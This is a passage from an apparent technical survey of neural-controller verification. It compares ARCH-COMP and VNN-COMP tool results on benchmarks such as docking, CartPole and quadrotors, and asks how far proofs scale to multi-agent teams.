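Nobody has yet solved the docking benchmark from its full starting set. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that rises with the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves little room for error, because the fastest, closest start has a speed of 0.396 and the limit there is 0.403, so a 2% over-approximation makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198. CORA's sets grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps.

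CartPole was hard for most tools. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of balancing takes 500 decisions, ten times as many as in any other benchmark. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of its volume.

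The two robot rows cover the same task with networks of the same size, but CORA was about 180 times as fast on the second. Training updated the second network's weights on whole sets of states instead of single points. As with the retrained networks in the tests of Akinwande and colleagues, network size alone is a poor guide to proof time.

The control period matters too. Three tools proved that the single pendulum's angle falls below 1 within half a second when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. In immrax, the network acts continuously, and with that change one simulated run misses the deadline. (For the attitude benchmark, the results for immrax conflict, since its table lists a violation and the text reports a proof.)

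In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations after most advisories, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences in ten steps. The CORA and CROWN-Reach analyses simplified this by covering one rule at a time, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. At one of the four starting climb rates, the proof succeeds under the first rule but the second leads to a violation, so a proof for one pilot rule doesn't cover the others.

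*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools that took part in 2025. The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances as they had in 2025. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. For example, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### What a second neural agent would add

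None of the 12 benchmarks contains two neural-controlled agents. In the car-following problem, the lead car brakes on a fixed command. The intruder aircraft flies a constant course, and the docking target spacecraft is passive. The other nine contain only one machine.

Ten of the competition's quadrotors would have 120 state variables. If they ignored one another, CORA could verify them separately in about five and a half minutes. If each policy reacted to all the others, a verifier that split the joint starting set as finely as CROWN-Reach did would have to check 1,024¹⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰. If each quadrotor reacted to only two neighbours and the verifier bounded one quadrotor at a time, splitting the starting states of all three equally finely would give 1,024³ pieces, or about a billion. At CROWN-Reach's speed, checking them would take about 115 years for each quadrotor. CORA took a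 hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time on the single quadrotor, so better methods could reduce this considerably, but each additional neighbour would still multiply the number of pieces.

The aircraft benchmark allows a rough comparison with published results for two agents. When one aircraft has an adviser and its pilot follows a fixed rule, the tools complete the verification for ten steps in less than half a second. Akintunde and colleagues gave both aircraft advisers and completed only three to five steps within an hour. Their networks were also about three times as large, and they asked a harder question, about strategies instead of a fixed pilot rule, so the second agent alone doesn't explain the difference in time.

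In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), the developers of GoTube v2.0 say it can handle any number of neural controllers. The tool builds a tube around simulated runs, and the tube contains all runs with a chosen confidence, so the guarantee is statistical. GoTube avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't pass an over-approximation from step to step. The competition did not test the claim about multiple controllers, because the organisers have used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024 and GoTube did not return in 2025 or 2026.

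For future editions, Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer dynamics and harder requirements, but not multiple agents. A multi-agent benchmark could reuse existing parts by adding more cars behind the car that follows the leader and giving each a copy of the car-following network. Each added car would then react to another neural-controlled car.

### Much larger networks, checked alone

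The networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, are far larger. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier must prove the condition or find an input that violates it within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones.

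The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. A controller like the quadrotor's, with 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, has about 9,300. These results do not imply that a tool could verify a closed loop with a controller of 138 million parameters.

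First, the input sets are often tiny. In some VGG-16 benchmark problems only one pixel can vary, while in others all 150,528 input values can. In another benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. If the input set becomes 100 times narrower, the range of each neuron's weighted sum shrinks by about the same factor, so roughly 100 times fewer neurons are undecided. So a huge network with a tiny input set can be easier to verify than a small controller that must work across a wide range of positions and speeds.

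Second, a verifier for an isolated network only has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any allowed change to an image makes the network choose the wrong label. It can choose its splits to settle that question and stop once it has an answer. In a closed loop, the verifier usually needs the whole set of possible actions at each step, and how they depend on the state, to compute which states the system can reach next.

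Third, a closed loop evaluates the controller at every time step, so unrolling 50 steps of a 500-neuron controller puts 25,000 neurons into one problem, with the equations of motion linking the copies. If the verifier goes step by step instead, errors accumulate as described earlier.

Difficulty also varies among networks of similar size that are verified on their own. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 of the regular questions, almost half. By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 image-classifier questions, which the proposer had chosen partly because earlier runs timed out.

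One VNN-COMP benchmark, *cersyve*, concerns closed loops. For each control task, it merges a policy, the equations of motion and a neural safety certificate into one network. The verifier checks, over the entire bounded state space, that a safe state is never followed by an unsafe one. As with an inductive invariant, proving this for one step is enough for an unlimited horizon. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark covers a wide input set and an unlimited horizon, but only for small merged networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

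A change to the competition's file format could make it easier to specify verification problems with several agents. Until 2026, the format could not express a property that involves several networks or several uses of the same network. The new version can, and all regular benchmarks now include a copy in it. For linear dynamics, it could express the ReBAR test, which checks whether two agents' policies can take them from a safe relative position into a collision in one step.

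Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which came second and was written largely with an AI coding tool, had no such errors. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program could check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

### Results for teams, method by method

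The table compares the multi-agent results from earlier sections by number of agents, network size and horizon. A dash means the method does not analyse the network's weights, so network size does not limit it directly.

| Method | Agents | Network per agent | Horizon | Dynamics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues, per-agent boxes | 9 vehicles | 30 hidden neurons | 5 steps | Linear | Proof of bounds on each vehicle's state |
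| ReBAR-MA | 10 | 40 hidden neurons | 1 step | Linear | Proof of where danger may lie, but not of safety |
| Akintunde and colleagues | 2 aircraft | 9 networks of 315 hidden neurons | 3 to 5 steps | Piecewise linear | Proof about available strategies |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | Any number | 8 hidden neurons | 5 steps | Finite-state game | Proof that two agents can survive in some run |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 2 and 4 | 16 recurrent neurons | Up to 18 steps | Piecewise linear | Proof |
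| Zhou and colleagues | Small team, reused for larger ones | Policy, barrier and Lyapunov networks | Unlimited | Model with bounded error | Proof for the model |
| Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, shields | Platoon of cars | – | Unlimited | Finitely many cases | Proof for the shielded model |
| Farooq and Iqbal, decision trees | 7 drones | Tree with about 1,800 branching points | 200 steps | Grid | Calculated probability, partly from samples |
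| Farooq and Iqbal, original networks | 5 drones | – | 200 steps | Grid | Statistical bound |
| Lin and Bansal | 3 cars | – | Fixed time | Nonlinear | Statistical bound |
| Choi, Aloor, Li and colleagues | 16 air taxis | – | Simulated trips | Nonlinear | Test, with guarantees for pairs only |
| Qin and colleagues | 1,024 drones | – | Simulated runs | Simulated drones | Test |
| GCBF+ | 1,024 | – | Simulated runs | Linear | Test |

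Multiplying the number of agents, hidden neurons per agent and time steps gives a rough measure of how much neural computation a proof covers. The platoon of Gates and colleagues has 9 × 30 × 5 = 1,350 neuron evaluations, and the two aircraft of Akintunde and colleagues have at most 2 × 315 × 5 = 3,150. The simple car in ARCH-COMP has only one controller but 500 × 50 = 25,000 evaluations, and CORA proved its requirement in 8 seconds. The two multi-agent proofs therefore cover about a twentieth and an eighth as much neural computation as the single-agent proof.

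The measure leaves out the number of state variables per agent and the size of the initial set. Each vehicle in the platoon has three state variables, compared with the quadrotor's 12, and both the platoon and the simple car start from very small sets. The measure also doesn't suit the result by Kouvaros and colleagues, which holds for every team size.

The two rows with an unlimited horizon rely on invariant sets, so the difficulty depends on how many states the set contains, not on the number of steps.

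Every proof in the table for more than ten agents reuses a small calculation for identical agents. The networks tested with 1,024 agents have no proof for even one pair of agents.
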